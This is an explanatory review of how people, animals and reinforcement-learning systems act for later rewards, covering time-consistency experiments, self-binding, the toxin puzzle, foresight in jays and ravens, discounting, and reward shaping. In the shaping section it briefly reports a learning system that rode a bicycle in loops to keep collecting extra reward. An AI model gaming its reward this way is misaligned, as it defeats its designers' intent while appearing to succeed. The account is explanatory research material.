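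In *Time Consistency*, Halevy (2015) asked first-year economics students in Vancouver to choose between $100 immediately and various amounts, from $99 to $110, a week later. They also chose between $100 in four weeks and the same range of amounts in five. Four weeks later, the same students made the second choice again, with the $100 now available immediately. A dice roll and a coin toss determined which of each student's choices counted. Some students were paid the amounts above, and the rest were paid about a tenth as much.

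Halevy separates three properties that earlier researchers had often confused. A student's choices are *stationary* if, at a single sitting, moving both payments by the same number of weeks makes no difference. They are *time invariant* if the student gives the same answer to "now or next week?" at two different sittings. They are *time consistent* if the student ranks the same two dated payments the same way at both sittings. Any two of these properties imply the third. So if a researcher asks people only once, finds that their choices are not stationary, and concludes that they will later change their minds, the researcher is assuming time invariance without testing it.

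The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz finds some appeal in time consistency but none in stationarity. He gives an example about wine in which a person violates stationarity without ever disagreeing with his future self. A man who wants wine only on his birthday does this. His preference depends on the date, but if he keeps it, he will have no reason to reproach himself when the day comes.

Among the 117 students Halevy analysed, 48 per cent gave the same answer about the same two dates at both sittings, and almost 60 per cent gave answers within a dollar of each other. Of the 61 who changed their answers, 37 became less patient and 24 more patient, a split not clearly different from chance. Halevy did not tell a second group of 59 in advance that they would choose again, and their results were similar. Only three students in the first group and five in the second behaved like textbook hyperbolic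 discounters, who are more impatient about today than about next month, and to the same degree whenever they are asked.

At the first sitting, another 25 students in the first group showed no bias toward the present or any other difference in how they treated near and distant payments. They still changed their minds later, so a single questionnaire would have missed them.

### Other reasons for changing one's mind

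Halevy's students had reasons to change their choices unrelated to how they valued time. Money in the hand is certain, but someone who promises money next week may not pay, or the student may miss the class. This could make a student impatient when one payment is today but not when both are next month. If the later payment then turns out to be as safe as she expected, she will stick to her original choice. Fifteen of the 117 students made choices that were time consistent but not stationary, as this explanation allows.

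The other explanation is a shortage of cash. A student who has just paid her rent may take $100 today over $110 next week without being short-sighted. Twenty-five students took every immediate payment on at least one of the lists that offered $100 on the spot, and only four of them answered the same way at both sittings. These 25 included 18 of the 37 students who had become less patient. *Be patient when measuring hyperbolic discounting* (2015) reports a field experiment that also supports caution. When people are short of money, neither kind of reversal is enough on its own to identify hyperbolic discounting.

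These explanations fit money better than wine. Most people spend money over days or weeks, so the date of a payment is not the date of the pleasure it buys. Halevy mentions an experiment by Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger in which people were consistent about money but inconsistent about when to do tedious work. He doubts the comparison, partly because the participants made their first decisions about work in a laboratory and their later ones online. If the difference is real, experiments with money will underestimate how often people give in to drink.

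Appetite may also help explain why the drinker's preference reverses. At nine the wine is near, but he also usually drinks at that hour, and he can hear his friends. These cues might make him thirsty even if the tavern wasn't going to serve him until midnight. Outside the laboratory, nearness and appetite usually occur together, and a hyperbola fitted to his choices would not separate their effects. The pigeons are more useful here because they were always hungry and only the delays changed. Delay alone can reverse a preference, at least in pigeons, but it may not explain every broken resolution.

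### Binding oneself beforehand

Hume raises an objection to his own account of government. If people always preferred near goods to distant ones, they could never agree to a restraint that made them give up the near for the distant, because anyone who chooses a means also chooses its end.

His answer is that people can choose the restraint while both goods are still far away. With the numbers above, a hyperbolic discounter ten days from the smaller good values the larger one 2.6 more, so she should be willing to pay up to that much for a lock on the door. One day before the smaller good, she would pay up to 5 to have the lock removed. She therefore has to fit the lock more than two days ahead, and she should not keep the key.

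In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), the economist Robert Strotz described two strategies for people who expect to change their minds. They can bind themselves, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast, or they can choose the best plan among those they will actually carry out. A drinker who knows he will go to the tavern if he is alone at nine can invite his sister to supper. If she is away and he can find no other way to stop himself, he might at least take very little money. The second strategy involves no self-deception, but it often means settling for less than one would like.

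Some pigeons can learn to bind themselves against a later temptation. In *Impulse control in pigeons*, Ainslie gave birds a small meal at once if they pecked a key and a larger one later if they did not. Most pecked on more than 95 per cent of trials. He then added a second key, which lit up earlier and which a bird could peck to prevent the first key from being offered. Three of the ten birds regularly pecked the second key, and they left it alone when it had no such effect. The other seven never learned to use it, but the three show that an agent can bind itself without a theory of its own weakness.

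Not many people choose to be bound. Halevy cites field studies in which 35 per cent of people accepted a restrictive pay scheme and 11 per cent of smokers took up a savings account meant to make them quit. Some who refused may have expected to keep their resolutions anyway. Others may have had sensible reasons to stay free, since a lock that keeps a drinker at home on an ordinary Monday would also keep him from a friend's wedding.

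### Personal rules

Ainslie thinks people usually keep pursuing distant goods without any external constraint. They make a *personal rule*, such as never drinking on weekdays, and treat each choice as a test case for the ones that follow. If they break the rule tonight, they lose more than the later benefit of not drinking tonight, because they will stop expecting to keep the rule tomorrow.

The arithmetic shows why this can work. Suppose a person chooses every day between 50 now and 100 in three days. If she considers only today's choice, the smaller good is worth 50 to her and the larger one 25. But if she thinks today's choice will settle all the others, she can add up their discounted values. Over fourteen days the smaller goods are still slightly ahead, at 162.6 against 160.6. Over fifteen days the larger ones are ahead by 166.2 to 165.9, and over thirty by about 225 to 200. Her preference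 changes because she evaluates the choices together, though she discounts the future exactly as much as before.

This helps with another of the drinker's difficulties. He may say at nine that one evening of drinking won't ruin his liver, and he is right, because his health at seventy depends on thousands of evenings. Even someone who didn't discount the future at all could ruin his health by deciding each evening separately whether to drink.

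The rule restrains him only to the extent that he believes tonight's choice will affect later ones. If he would drink tomorrow whatever he did tonight, staying in tonight gains him almost nothing. If he can tell himself that tonight is different because a friend is visiting, he can drink and still trust the rule. So a vague rule to drink less is much easier to evade than a rule never to drink on weekdays. But a strict rule can make a single lapse disastrous, because someone who breaks it once may conclude that he will never keep it.

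In *Shaping your past selves*, Peijnenburg proposes that a choice can shape the past as well as set a precedent. If the drinker stays in tonight, last week's sober Monday becomes the start of a reform. If he goes out, it was just an evening when he happened to have a cold. His choice tonight doesn't alter what he did on Monday, but it changes what Monday was part of, and some people will care about that. In *Models of preference reversals and personal rules*, Arló-Costa (2005) questions whether these phenomena require a utility function of a particular shape, and compares Ainslie's account with theories that describe choice as a procedure. The question is fair, because the drinker's reason for following a rule about evenings that hardly matter one by one doesn't depend on hyperbolic discounting.

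### Plans and resolutions

Once someone has decided to spend the evening with his sister, he usually looks for his coat without calculating the value of the next thirty evenings.

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Michael Bratman argued that an intention is more than a strong desire. A desire is one consideration among others when a person deliberates, but an intention settles the matter. Once the drinker intends to visit his sister at nine, he stops weighing the visit against the tavern and starts to think about how to get there. He turns down an invitation to play cards at the same hour because he can't do both. If he reconsidered the visit whenever he had a new thought, neither he nor his sister could rely on him to go.

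An intention needs some resistance to reconsideration, but Bratman did not think that people should keep every plan. If the sister falls ill with something contagious, the drinker should reconsider. Good habits about when to reconsider will serve a person better than stubbornness or constant review.

Richard Holton applied this idea to temptation, most fully in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009). For him a *resolution* is an intention that a person forms to withstand desires he expects to have later. Temptation often changes what people judge to be best as well as what they want. By nine the drinker may sincerely think that a quiet night at home would be bad for him. If he deliberates then, he will probably decide to go out. Holton calls this weakness of will if the drinker has revised his resolution too readily, even though he has not acted against his judgment and so has not shown akrasia.

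Holton advises remembering the resolution and not reopening it. This is compatible with Locke's advice to examine, because the two apply at different times. A man who examined the question carefully in the morning may do better to leave it alone at nine that evening.

Some changes of mind are reasonable, though. Someone who has resolved never to see a doctor should reconsider if he finds a lump, however old or firm the resolution. Holton needs a way to tell new information from temptation that looks like new information, and the person who has to tell them apart is the one tempted by the wine. It probably helps to decide in advance what would be a good enough reason to go out. Hume had tried "repeated resolution", reflection and the advice of friends, but he found them ineffectual and preferred restraints.

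### The toxin puzzle

Even if a plan can settle what a person will do, she may not be able to form one whenever having it would benefit her. Gregory Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983) tests this. An eccentric billionaire offers a woman a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do her no lasting harm. He has a machine that can detect whether she has the intention, and if she does, he will put the money in her account in the morning. She keeps the money whether or not she drinks the toxin. She may not hire someone to force her, make a bet she would lose by not drinking, or have herself hypnotized.

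The money looks easy to earn, but she will find it hard to form the intention:

1. By tomorrow afternoon she will either have the money or not, and drinking the toxin will make no difference to which.
2. She will then have a good reason not to drink it and no reason to drink it.
3. She knows all this tonight, so she expects not to drink it.
4. A rational person cannot intend to do something that she expects to decide against for good reason.

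So if she is rational and clear-headed, she won't get the million. Kavka concluded that what a person can intend depends on her reasons for acting, and that a reward for merely intending to act is not such a reason. Belief is similar. Someone offered a million dollars to believe that it is raining will wish he believed it, but he will still look out of the window to decide whether it is.

Unlike the woman's reason for her plan, which ends at midnight, the drinker's reason continues to apply. He resolves at breakfast to stay in because he wants to be well at seventy. At nine that evening he can still serve that end by staying in, even if he no longer wants it as much.

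Bratman later proposed a test that separates the two cases. At the moment of action, a person should ask whether she will later be glad if she keeps to her plan and regret it if she does not. The drinker will probably be glad in the morning that he stayed in, so he has a reason to keep his plan against his present inclination. The woman has no such reason, because she will have stomach cramps and see that she could have thrown the toxin away and still kept the money.

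Bratman's test gives the right answer in both cases, but "afterwards" is rather vague. The drinker might be sorry at eleven, when his friends go past singing, and glad at breakfast. People can also become attached to bad plans. A man who has spent thirty years on a feud may be glad he never gave it up, even though he was wrong to start it. The test works best for people whose later feelings we have some reason to trust.

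David Gauthier held that the woman should drink, because he compared whole courses of action. If she adopts the plan and carries it out, she gets a million dollars and a day's illness, which is much better than getting neither. He thought that if the plan was worth adopting and nothing has turned out differently from what she expected, it is rational for her to carry it out. A person who reasons this way can form the intention and collect the money.

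Gauthier is right that it would pay to be such a person, but it doesn't follow that she acts sensibly that afternoon, when she makes herself ill for money she already has. The billionaire could as easily have rewarded people for being disposed to put their hands in a fire, and the reward wouldn't make it sensible to do so.

She would have a better reason to drink the toxin if the billionaire made the same offer every week. If she didn't drink it this week, she probably wouldn't believe herself next Sunday when she said she would, and she would lose the next million. That is a personal rule of Ainslie's kind, and it works because she still has something to gain. But if she knows that the tenth offer will be the last, she will have no reason to drink after that one, so she cannot intend to. Drinking after the ninth then cannot help her win the tenth, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier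 week, back to the first. The drinker never knows which evening will be his last, so this reasoning does not undermine his own rule.

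## Experiments on foresight in people and animals

Locke thought a person could come to want a distant good by considering it as if it were present. Psychologists test a similar idea with *episodic future thinking*, in which people imagine a particular event in their own future. They then check whether those people choose larger, later rewards more often.

Peters and Büchel (2010) ran one of the first of these experiments. Participants chose between money at once and larger sums, such as €35, that would arrive 30 or 45 days later. On half the trials, the offer came with a reminder of something the participant had already planned for around the day the money was due, such as a holiday. According to *The role of simulation in intertemporal choices*, these reminders made people choose the later money more often. Most later experiments follow the same plan. *Behavioral trainings and manipulations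 to reduce delay discounting*, a 2019 review, reports that 20 of 24 experiments found less discounting.

In *Promoting Farsighted Decisions via Episodic Future Thinking*, Rösch, Stramaccia and Benoit combined 174 results from 58 studies with 3,882 participants. Imagining the future made choices more patient by an average of 0.44 standard deviations. If patience follows a bell curve, the average person who has just imagined a future event is more patient than about two-thirds of those who haven't. That is a respectable effect for a short exercise, although results varied between studies far more than chance would explain. A newer meta-analysis, *Episodic future thinking improves intertemporal choice and food choice* (2024), covers only people with higher weight and reaches the conclusion stated in its title.

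A participant who pictures her sister's wedding and then chooses between money now and money later may guess what the experimenters hope to find. Rösch and colleagues therefore graded the studies by how easily participants could have guessed the purpose. The effect was 0.53 where guessing was hardest, 0.20 where it was moderately easy and 0.38 where it was easiest. If participants were only trying to please the experimenters, the effect should have been smallest where guessing was hardest, but it was largest there. This is reassuring, though the grades are only estimates and don't show whether participants actually guessed the purpose.

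### What the imagining does

Imagining something isn't enough by itself. Thinking about the future still had an effect of 0.43 when the comparison group imagined recent events in equal detail. Recalling past episodes reduces discounting less dependably. In three experiments, Duff, Olsen and colleagues (2024), in *A fragile effect*, found that it did so on some measures and against some comparison tasks but not others. Thinking about the future in general terms doesn't seem to be enough either, because people who imagined a specific scene were more patient, and more vivid scenes had larger effects.

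Locke would have expected all this, but he wanted people to contemplate the good that they were in danger of neglecting, and most of these participants imagined something else. For example, a woman who pictures a wedding becomes more willing to wait for money unrelated to it. O'Donnell, Hollis-Hansen and Epstein (2018), in *Mix and Match*, had some of their 160 participants imagine events at the same delays as the money and others imagine events at different delays. Matching the delays made no difference to how much participants discounted. So the imagining can't work only by making the later money seem closer. It may turn people's attention to the future in general, or perhaps just put them in a better mood.

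Picturing the good itself seems to help more. The effect was 0.71 when participants imagined enjoying the later reward or its consequences, and 0.39 when they imagined any future event they liked. The first result is the better test of Locke's advice, and it supports him.

The experiments give less support to Locke's view that only uneasiness moves the will. Imagining pleasant events had an effect of 0.52 on patience, and imagining neutral ones had an effect of 0.18. The effect for unpleasant events was −0.18, but this estimate is too imprecise to show whether they make people less patient or do nothing. Someone happily picturing a holiday doesn't seem to be suffering, yet she becomes more willing to wait. Locke could reply, as he could to Moore about the port, that she is still slightly uneasy. But the simplest reading of the results is that a pleasant thought can change what people choose.

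The results for unpleasant events don't contradict Locke's suggestion that a man about to drink should imagine the headache. The headache would result from drinking the wine, so imagining it makes the wine less attractive. In most of these experiments, the imagined event belonged to the future in which the larger reward would arrive, so imagining a gloomy event could only make that future less attractive.

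Among people prone to impulsive choices, such as those with obesity or a substance use disorder, imagining the future improved choices about food, alcohol and smoking, with an effect size of 0.57. Among everyone else the effect size was 0.13, which is not clearly different from zero. Perhaps people who already eat and drink sensibly have little room to improve.

### People who cannot picture their future

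The patient known as K.C. suffered a severe head injury in a traffic accident, which damaged the hippocampus on both sides of his brain, among other areas. According to *Eliminating episodic memory?*, he could not recollect anything that had ever happened to him or imagine anything that might happen to him.

People can apparently give weight to later goods without picturing them. In *Future decision‐making without episodic mental time travel*, Kwan, Craver and colleagues (2012) offered K.C., a man with amnesia who could not imagine his own future, choices between a smaller sum now and a larger sum later. He discounted later rewards about as steeply and consistently as healthy people did. He couldn't explain why he sometimes chose the larger, later sum, and when an interviewer asked what he would do with the money, he kept saying that he supposed he would put it in the bank. Other patients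 with similar amnesia also chose normally. Most said that they went by a gut feeling, but one man drew on his old profession to estimate inflation and interest.

So people can take the future into account without imagining it. K.C. presumably still knew that $2,000 is a lot of money and that ten years is a long time, and he could weigh one against the other as he might have weighed price against quality in a shop. Locke's account allows for this, since it doesn't make every new desire depend on picturing something.

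Money may make the task too easy, though. A person can know that more money is better without imagining anything in particular, but it is hard to appreciate being well at seventy without some idea of what illness is like. The money was also imaginary, so a patient who said he would wait a year for it didn't have to wait. His answers show what he preferred when asked, but they are weak evidence that the preference would have led him to wait.

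In *The Hippocampus Contributes to Temporal Discounting*, Patt, Hunsberger and colleagues (2023) tested seven amnesic patients and 16 healthy people on choices that involved real waiting. Participants could see a photograph immediately with thick black lines across it, or see the whole photograph after a delay of one to 25 seconds. The computer added any time saved by choosing the immediate photograph, so impatient choices didn't let anyone finish early. On the usual questions about imaginary money, the patients chose much as the healthy participants did. With the photographs, unlike the healthy participants, they kept choosing the whole picture even as the wait grew longer.

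Patients who cannot imagine future scenes were, if anything, too willing to wait, which is the opposite of what one would expect if losing that ability made people favor immediate rewards. They may have had trouble learning from each trial how tedious the last delay had been. But 25 seconds is a short delay, and few people are strongly tempted by a picture of a landscape.

The evidence on whether amnesic patients can benefit from reminders of future events is mixed. In *Cueing the personal future to reduce discounting in intertemporal choice*, Kwan, Craver and colleagues gave six patients and 20 healthy people reminders of events in their own futures. To the researchers' surprise, the reminders could shift the patients' choices too. Rösch and colleagues cite this study as evidence that reminders do not help patients, but its abstract reports the opposite. Two other studies they cite, one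 by Lebreton and colleagues and one by Palombo and colleagues, do support their conclusion. Kwan and colleagues suggest that a reminder may prompt patients to think of facts about their lives, such as the date of a daughter's wedding, instead of picturing scenes.

*Subjective Time in Dementia* reports that people with Alzheimer's disease, or with the milder impairment that often comes before it, do discount more steeply when their memory and imagination are worse. But dementia damages more than imagination, so K.C. is the clearer case. Imagining the future vividly helps people choose later goods, and may help a great deal for some goods, but people can give later goods weight without it.

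### Acting for a need one does not feel

A woman who buys food for the week just after a large lunch is providing for hunger she doesn't feel. *Route-planning and the comparative study of future-thinking* (Thom and Clayton, 2015) describes the *Bischof-Köhler hypothesis* as the claim that other animals cannot detach themselves from the present to consider their future drives. On this view, an animal might work hard to get food when it is hungry, but it would never prepare, while full, for being hungry tomorrow.

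According to the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, only humans can be moved by a desire they expect to have later, as Nagel's traveller is when she learns Italian in March because she will want to speak it in July. The hypothesis still allows other animals to plan for what they already want. Researchers followed five wild female chimpanzees for 275 days and found that their travel took account of competition from other species for the fruit they ate at breakfast. This is consistent with the hypothesis, because a chimpanzee that sets out early to reach figs before its rivals may already want the figs when it leaves.

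For the same reason, a test has to exclude a present desire for the reward. The psychologist Endel Tulving proposed the spoon test, named after an Estonian story about a girl who dreams of a party with a wonderful pudding but has no spoon to eat it with. The next night she goes to bed with a spoon under her pillow. To pass the test, an animal must collect a tool in one place for later use in another, with nothing present to prompt the choice. Yet the girl would presumably have liked some pudding at bedtime too, so her story is a better test of planning ahead than of acting for a future need. *Neuroscientist's Behavioral Toolbox for Studying Episodic-Like Memory*, which retells the story, reports the view that a present desire for the reward is the hardest thing to rule out.

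People, too, are not very good at choosing for a future need that differs from their present one. In experiments like the one reported in *“These pretzels are making me thirsty” so I'll have water tomorrow*, adults who eat salty snacks tend to favour water for the next day, when they will no longer be thirsty. Any difference between people and other animals in this ability may be a matter of degree.

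### Jays that store breakfast

Western scrub-jays hide food and come back for it later. Raby and colleagues (2007) let jays learn that they would get breakfast after a night in one compartment but not after a night in another. One evening, the researchers gave the birds nuts that they could hide in either place. The jays hid more in the compartment where they had learned to expect no breakfast. *Episodic memory in animals?* describes a second experiment, in which one compartment always had peanuts in the morning and the other had kibble. The jays tended to store peanuts in the kibble compartment and kibble in the peanut compartment.

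A jay that has gone hungry somewhere might simply associate that place with hunger, and hide food when something reminds it of being hungry. This could explain the first result but not easily the second, because both compartments had breakfast and only the kind of food differed. Neither experiment shows that the birds were acting against their appetite at the time, since a jay that hides peanuts in the evening may well want peanuts then.

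Correia and colleagues (2007) separated present appetite from future appetite by relying on the fact that a jay that has just eaten a lot of one food wants it less for a while. They fed the birds one food before letting them hide food, and a different food before letting them recover it. A bird that followed its present appetite would hide the second food, but would no longer want it when the time came to recover it. The jays did this at first, but after going through the sequence once, they hid more of the food that they didn't want then but would want later.

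This is the best evidence from these tests against the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, because the birds' present and future appetites conflicted. Cheke and Clayton later reported that Eurasian jays could also override a current desire and provide for two separate future needs. The main worry is that evolution may have given jays specialized ways of learning what to hide and where, which may be of little use for anything else.

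### Apes and ravens that keep tools

Apes and ravens don't depend on tools and tokens in the wild as jays depend on hidden food, so a narrow instinct is less likely to explain how they use them. Mulcahy and Call (2006) taught orangutans and bonobos to get a treat from an apparatus with a tube or a hook. They then blocked the apparatus and let each ape choose from one useful tool and three useless objects. The ape had to leave the room, wait, and return with what it had chosen. Guessing would give the right tool a quarter of the time. The apes did better than that in 16 trials with a one-hour wait and in 12 trials with a 14-hour wait.

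As a control, Mulcahy and Call gave two new apes the treat if they came back with the hook, without requiring them to use it. If the apes in the earlier tests had learned only that carrying a hook leads to food, these two should have learned it as well. They came back with the right tool only twice in 16 trials. Mulcahy and Call concluded that the first group had planned.

Kabadayi and Osvath (2017) gave ravens a similar task. The birds learned to get a good piece of food by dropping a stone into a box or by trading a bottle cap with a human. They mostly chose the useful object over three distractors, both when they had to wait 15 minutes to use it and when they had to wait 17 hours. When the researchers added a less attractive piece of food that the birds could eat straight away, the ravens usually still took the stone or the bottle cap.

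None of these animals had to act against a present desire. An ape that saves a hook to get a grape later would probably like a grape now too. So the experiments provide little evidence for or against the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, although people often cite them against it. They are evidence about planning, but critics doubt even that, because the animals had already learned that these objects lead to food. *Great apes can defer exchange* found that chimpanzees and orangutans could keep an object and trade it for food much later, but it acknowledged that so much training might have made the object attractive in itself.

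### Lind's model

Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, showed how *conditioned reinforcement* could make this happen. Dog trainers who use clickers rely on the same effect. A dog that has often heard a click just before getting food starts to find the click rewarding, and will learn new tricks that earn it only clicks.

Lind's simulated animal stores two kinds of number, the value *v* of doing something in a situation and the learned value *w* of being in that situation. Suppose it acts and ends up in a new situation with an inborn value *u* (positive for food, zero for a stone) and a learned value *w*′. Then

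- *v* changes by *α*(*u* + *w*′ − *v*), and
- the *w* of the situation it has just left changes by *α*(*u* + *w*′ − *w*),

where *α* sets how fast it learns. Each number moves part of the way toward the value of what came next. The animal usually does whatever has the highest *v*, with some randomness.

The table follows a simulated raven that picks up a stone, meets the apparatus, uses the stone and eats. The simulation uses Lind's settings (*α* is 0.2, the food is worth 6 and every action starts with a value of 1), but leaves out the small penalty he gives each action. The last column leaves out conditioned reinforcement, so the bird learns only from rewards whose value is inborn.

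| Rewarded runs | Value of reaching the apparatus | Value of taking the stone | Value of taking the stone, no conditioned reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 2.16 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 2.93 | 1.14 | 0.51 |
| 8 | 4.99 | 3.15 | 0.17 |
| 35 | 6.00 | 5.98 | 0.00 |

In Lind's model, taking the stone becomes less attractive at first because no food follows immediately. Once the apparatus becomes valuable, its value spreads back to the stone. The real ravens had at least eight practice runs with the stone and 35 with the bottle cap. Lind set the value of the less attractive food at 2, so after 35 runs a bird in his model is about fifty times as likely to take the bottle cap as the food in front of it. The bird takes the cap simply because it values it more, even though the choice looks like self-control.

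When Lind ran 500 simulated animals through each experiment, they chose the useful objects well above chance, and the ravens did better than the apes, as the real ones had. He attributes the difference to training, because the apes had less practice and only the ravens could learn beforehand that the distractors were worthless. Waiting 17 hours makes hardly any difference in the model, because the learned values stay in long-term memory. Without conditioned reinforcement, the simulated ravens chose the small piece of food.

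The model underestimates how well the real ravens did with the stone, which Lind attributes to their long experience with people and puzzles. It fits worst in the control with the two new apes, which brought back the hook less often than it predicts. Lind replies that the link between hook and treat was harder to learn when the apes didn't have to use the hook. That may be true, but explanations like this can usually be found after the fact. He also had to guess how much the ravens preferred one food to the other, since nobody had measured it.

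Lind claims only that these experiments cannot rule out associative learning, and he has shown that. If he is right about the ravens, they serve a later good without thinking of it. In his model, earlier meals have given the stone a value that moves the raven now, and nothing represents the next meal. The drinker's evening walk worked in much the same way once he liked the canal for itself.

Lind says that his model doesn't cover the jays, because it leaves out changes in appetite and the instincts of a bird that hides food. A simulated jay would value peanuts just as highly after eating a bagful. Lind thinks that one could add hunger to the model as an internal stimulus, which might explain the behavior of Correia's birds, but until someone does this, the model is no reason to doubt the evidence from those birds.

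### Telling the two accounts apart

When critics objected to the raven experiment, Osvath and Kabadayi replied in 2018 that flexible planning means making decisions about futures beyond what the animal can currently sense, in matters for which evolution hasn't specially prepared it. But Lind's simulated ravens also meet this definition, so it doesn't settle the disagreement over how the animal achieves what it does.

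Other evidence shows that birds have abilities beyond associative learning. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, a 2020 review, points out that chicks with no earlier experience of detour problems can find their way round a barrier, which means first moving away from what they want. But it lists planning in ravens among the abilities still in dispute.

Lind recommends testing animals without rewarding them during the test, so that they can't learn the right answer as they go. Experimenters can also make two tools equally familiar and have the right choice depend on the upcoming task. *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (Boeckle et al., 2020) used a similar design. A crow saw a baited apparatus, chose among five objects five minutes later, and got access to the apparatus ten minutes after that. For each of two apparatuses, the crows chose the tool that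 fitted over both a previously useful tool and a small piece of food.

A single stored value for each tool can't explain this, since the crow would then take the same tool whichever apparatus it had seen. But a crow could still choose the right tool without picturing the future if it remembered the apparatus and had learned which tool went with it. Like the ravens, the crows probably also wanted the food all along. A harder test would combine this design with Correia's by letting a crow eat its fill of one food, then offering it a tool that would get more of that food the next day.

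## How learned systems come to act for later rewards

In Lind's model, a raven picks up a stone because the value of later meals has spread back to the stone. Many artificial systems learn to act for later rewards by much the same rule. Some also work out future moves before making the first one, and researchers have begun to find representations of those moves inside the networks.

### Adding up later rewards

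Reinforcement learning trains a system to collect as much reward as it can over time, not just on the next move. The total it tries to increase is the *return*:

*G* = *r*₁ + *γr*₂ + *γ*²*r*₃ + …

Here *r*₁ is the reward for the next move, *r*₂ the reward for the move after that, and so on. The *discount factor*, *γ*, is a number from 0 to 1 that the designer usually chooses. The discounting is exponential, but delay is measured in moves instead of days. With *γ* at 0, only the next reward counts. With *γ* at 0.9, the weights of an endless series of rewards add up to ten times the weight of the first, and with *γ* at 0.99 they add up to a hundred times its weight.

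Suppose a system can take a reward of 3 and stop, or make four moves, the last of which gives a reward of 10. The 10 comes three moves later than the 3 would, so with a discount factor *γ* of 0.9 the long route is worth 0.9³ × 10, or 7.29, which is more than 3. With *γ* at 0.6 it is worth only 2.16, so the smaller, earlier reward is better. The two are equal when *γ* is about 0.67.

The *value* of a state is the return that a system can expect from there. On the long route, the value is 10 just before the last move, 9 one move earlier, 8.1 before that, and 7.29 at the start. Each value is nine-tenths of the next. The *Bellman equation* gives the general rule for a system that always makes the best choice:

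*V*(*s*) = the largest available *r* + *γV*(*s*′)

Here *s* is the present state and *s*′ is the state a move leads to. If chance affects where a move leads, the equation uses an average. A system with correct values therefore needs to look only one move ahead. At the start it compares 3 with 0.9 × 8.1, which is 7.29, and takes the long route.

### How the estimates move backward

A new system does not know these values and has to estimate them from experience. In *temporal-difference learning*, it corrects its value estimate for a state after each move:

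*V*(*s*) ← *V*(*s*) + *α*[*r* + *γV*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)]

This is Lind's rule for the learned value of a situation, with *γ* added to discount what comes later. As in his model, the learning rate *α* sets how much each estimate changes.

The table shows how a system's estimates change when they start at 0 and it takes the long route four times, with *γ* at 0.9 and *α* at 1. The first column of estimates is for setting out on the long route rather than for taking the 3.

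| Run | At the start | After one move | After two moves | After three moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| 3 | 0 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |
| 4 | 7.29 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

On the first run, the system learns only that the last move brings a reward. On the second, it learns that the move before it leads to the rewarded move. Each later run extends this learning one move further back, until it reaches the first move.

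A system that always followed its highest estimate might never make these four runs. If it tried the quick payment first, it would learn that the payment was worth 3, while its estimate for the long route would still be 0. Designers therefore make systems sometimes try other moves at random. If this system sets out on the long route in one run out of ten, it will need about forty runs to learn that the long route is better. It will need more if the learning rate is lower. With *α* at 0.5, the estimate for setting out passes 3 only after seven trips along the long route. A low rate is still useful, because with *α* at 1 a single lucky result would erase everything the system had learned about that move.

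Like Lind's raven, the system acts on a value learned from earlier rewards, and nothing in it represents the reward to come. The number 7.29 doesn't even indicate when that reward will arrive, since an immediate reward of 7.29 would have the same value. The estimate is the kind of present cause Locke asked for, but it is poor evidence that the system is aiming at a remote good.

### Supplying foresight in advance

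If a reward comes after hundreds of moves, a system may never reach it by trying moves at random. Designers sometimes add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called *shaping*, but this can go wrong. In one early experiment, a system learning to ride a bicycle got extra reward for progress toward its goal and learned to ride in a loop, collecting the extra reward again and again.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known failures of shaping to extra rewards that lack a particular form. In the safe form, the designer gives each state a number called its *potential*, Φ, and adds this to the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′:

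*F* = *γ*Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

Moving toward a high potential brings extra reward, and moving away again takes it back. With discounting, the extra rewards along a route add up to

−Φ(*s*₀) + *γ*Φ(*s*₁) − *γ*Φ(*s*₁) + *γ*²Φ(*s*₂) − …

All the terms cancel except the first, as long as the potential is 0 once the task is over. Every route from the start therefore loses the same amount, Φ(*s*₀), so the best route stays the best and riding in a loop gains nothing. Ng and colleagues also showed that, apart from simple changes such as doubling all the rewards, any other change to them may make a worse policy look best without further assumptions about the task.

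Suppose the designer uses the correct values as potentials in the four-move task. The first move along the long route now brings 0.9 × 8.1 − 7.29, which is 0. The next two moves also bring 0, and the last brings 10 − 10, which is 0 too. Taking the quick reward brings 3 − 7.29, or −4.29, so a system that maximizes only its next reward will now take the long route.

This works only because the values were already correct. Suppose the designer wrongly gives the state after the first move a potential of 2 instead of 8.1. The first move then brings −5.49, which is worse than the −4.29 from the quick payment, so a shortsighted system will take the payment. A system that adds up the whole return will still choose correctly, because the second move makes up for the error. Ng's result thus protects farsighted systems from bad potentials without making shortsighted systems farsighted. The potentials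 can be slightly wrong, since any value above 3.34 for that state would work in this example, but they must put the choices in the right order, which is difficult to achieve.

Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a system with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that starts with the potentials built into its value estimates. In both cases, the foresight comes from whoever supplied the potentials. Similarly, a child may practise scales for her teacher's praise without knowing how they will help her later, as long as the teacher knows. An overseer could also supply foresight by basing approval of each of a system's actions on that action's later effects.

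Designers rarely know the correct values in advance, and if they did, the system would have little left to learn. They can instead base potentials on how far the system is from its goal or how many subgoals it has reached. These are only guesses at the correct values, and distance can be a poor guide when there is a wall in the way.

### Plans in a network that pushes boxes

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player walks around a small grid and pushes boxes onto targets. Planning helps because the player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make a level impossible to finish.

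Some game-playing programs have an explicit model of their environment and use it to compare possible sequences of moves. A *model-free* system has no such component. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) investigated whether a model-free network could learn to plan anyway in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. Their network had trained on 250 million moves and performed three rounds of internal computation before each move. Networks of this type solve more Sokoban levels when given extra time to compute, but that alone does not prove they plan.

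To find out, Bush and colleagues trained *probes*, simple classifiers that predict something from a network's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Either could also predict "never". The probes were much more accurate when given the network's activity than when given only the board, so they were not just solving the puzzles themselves.

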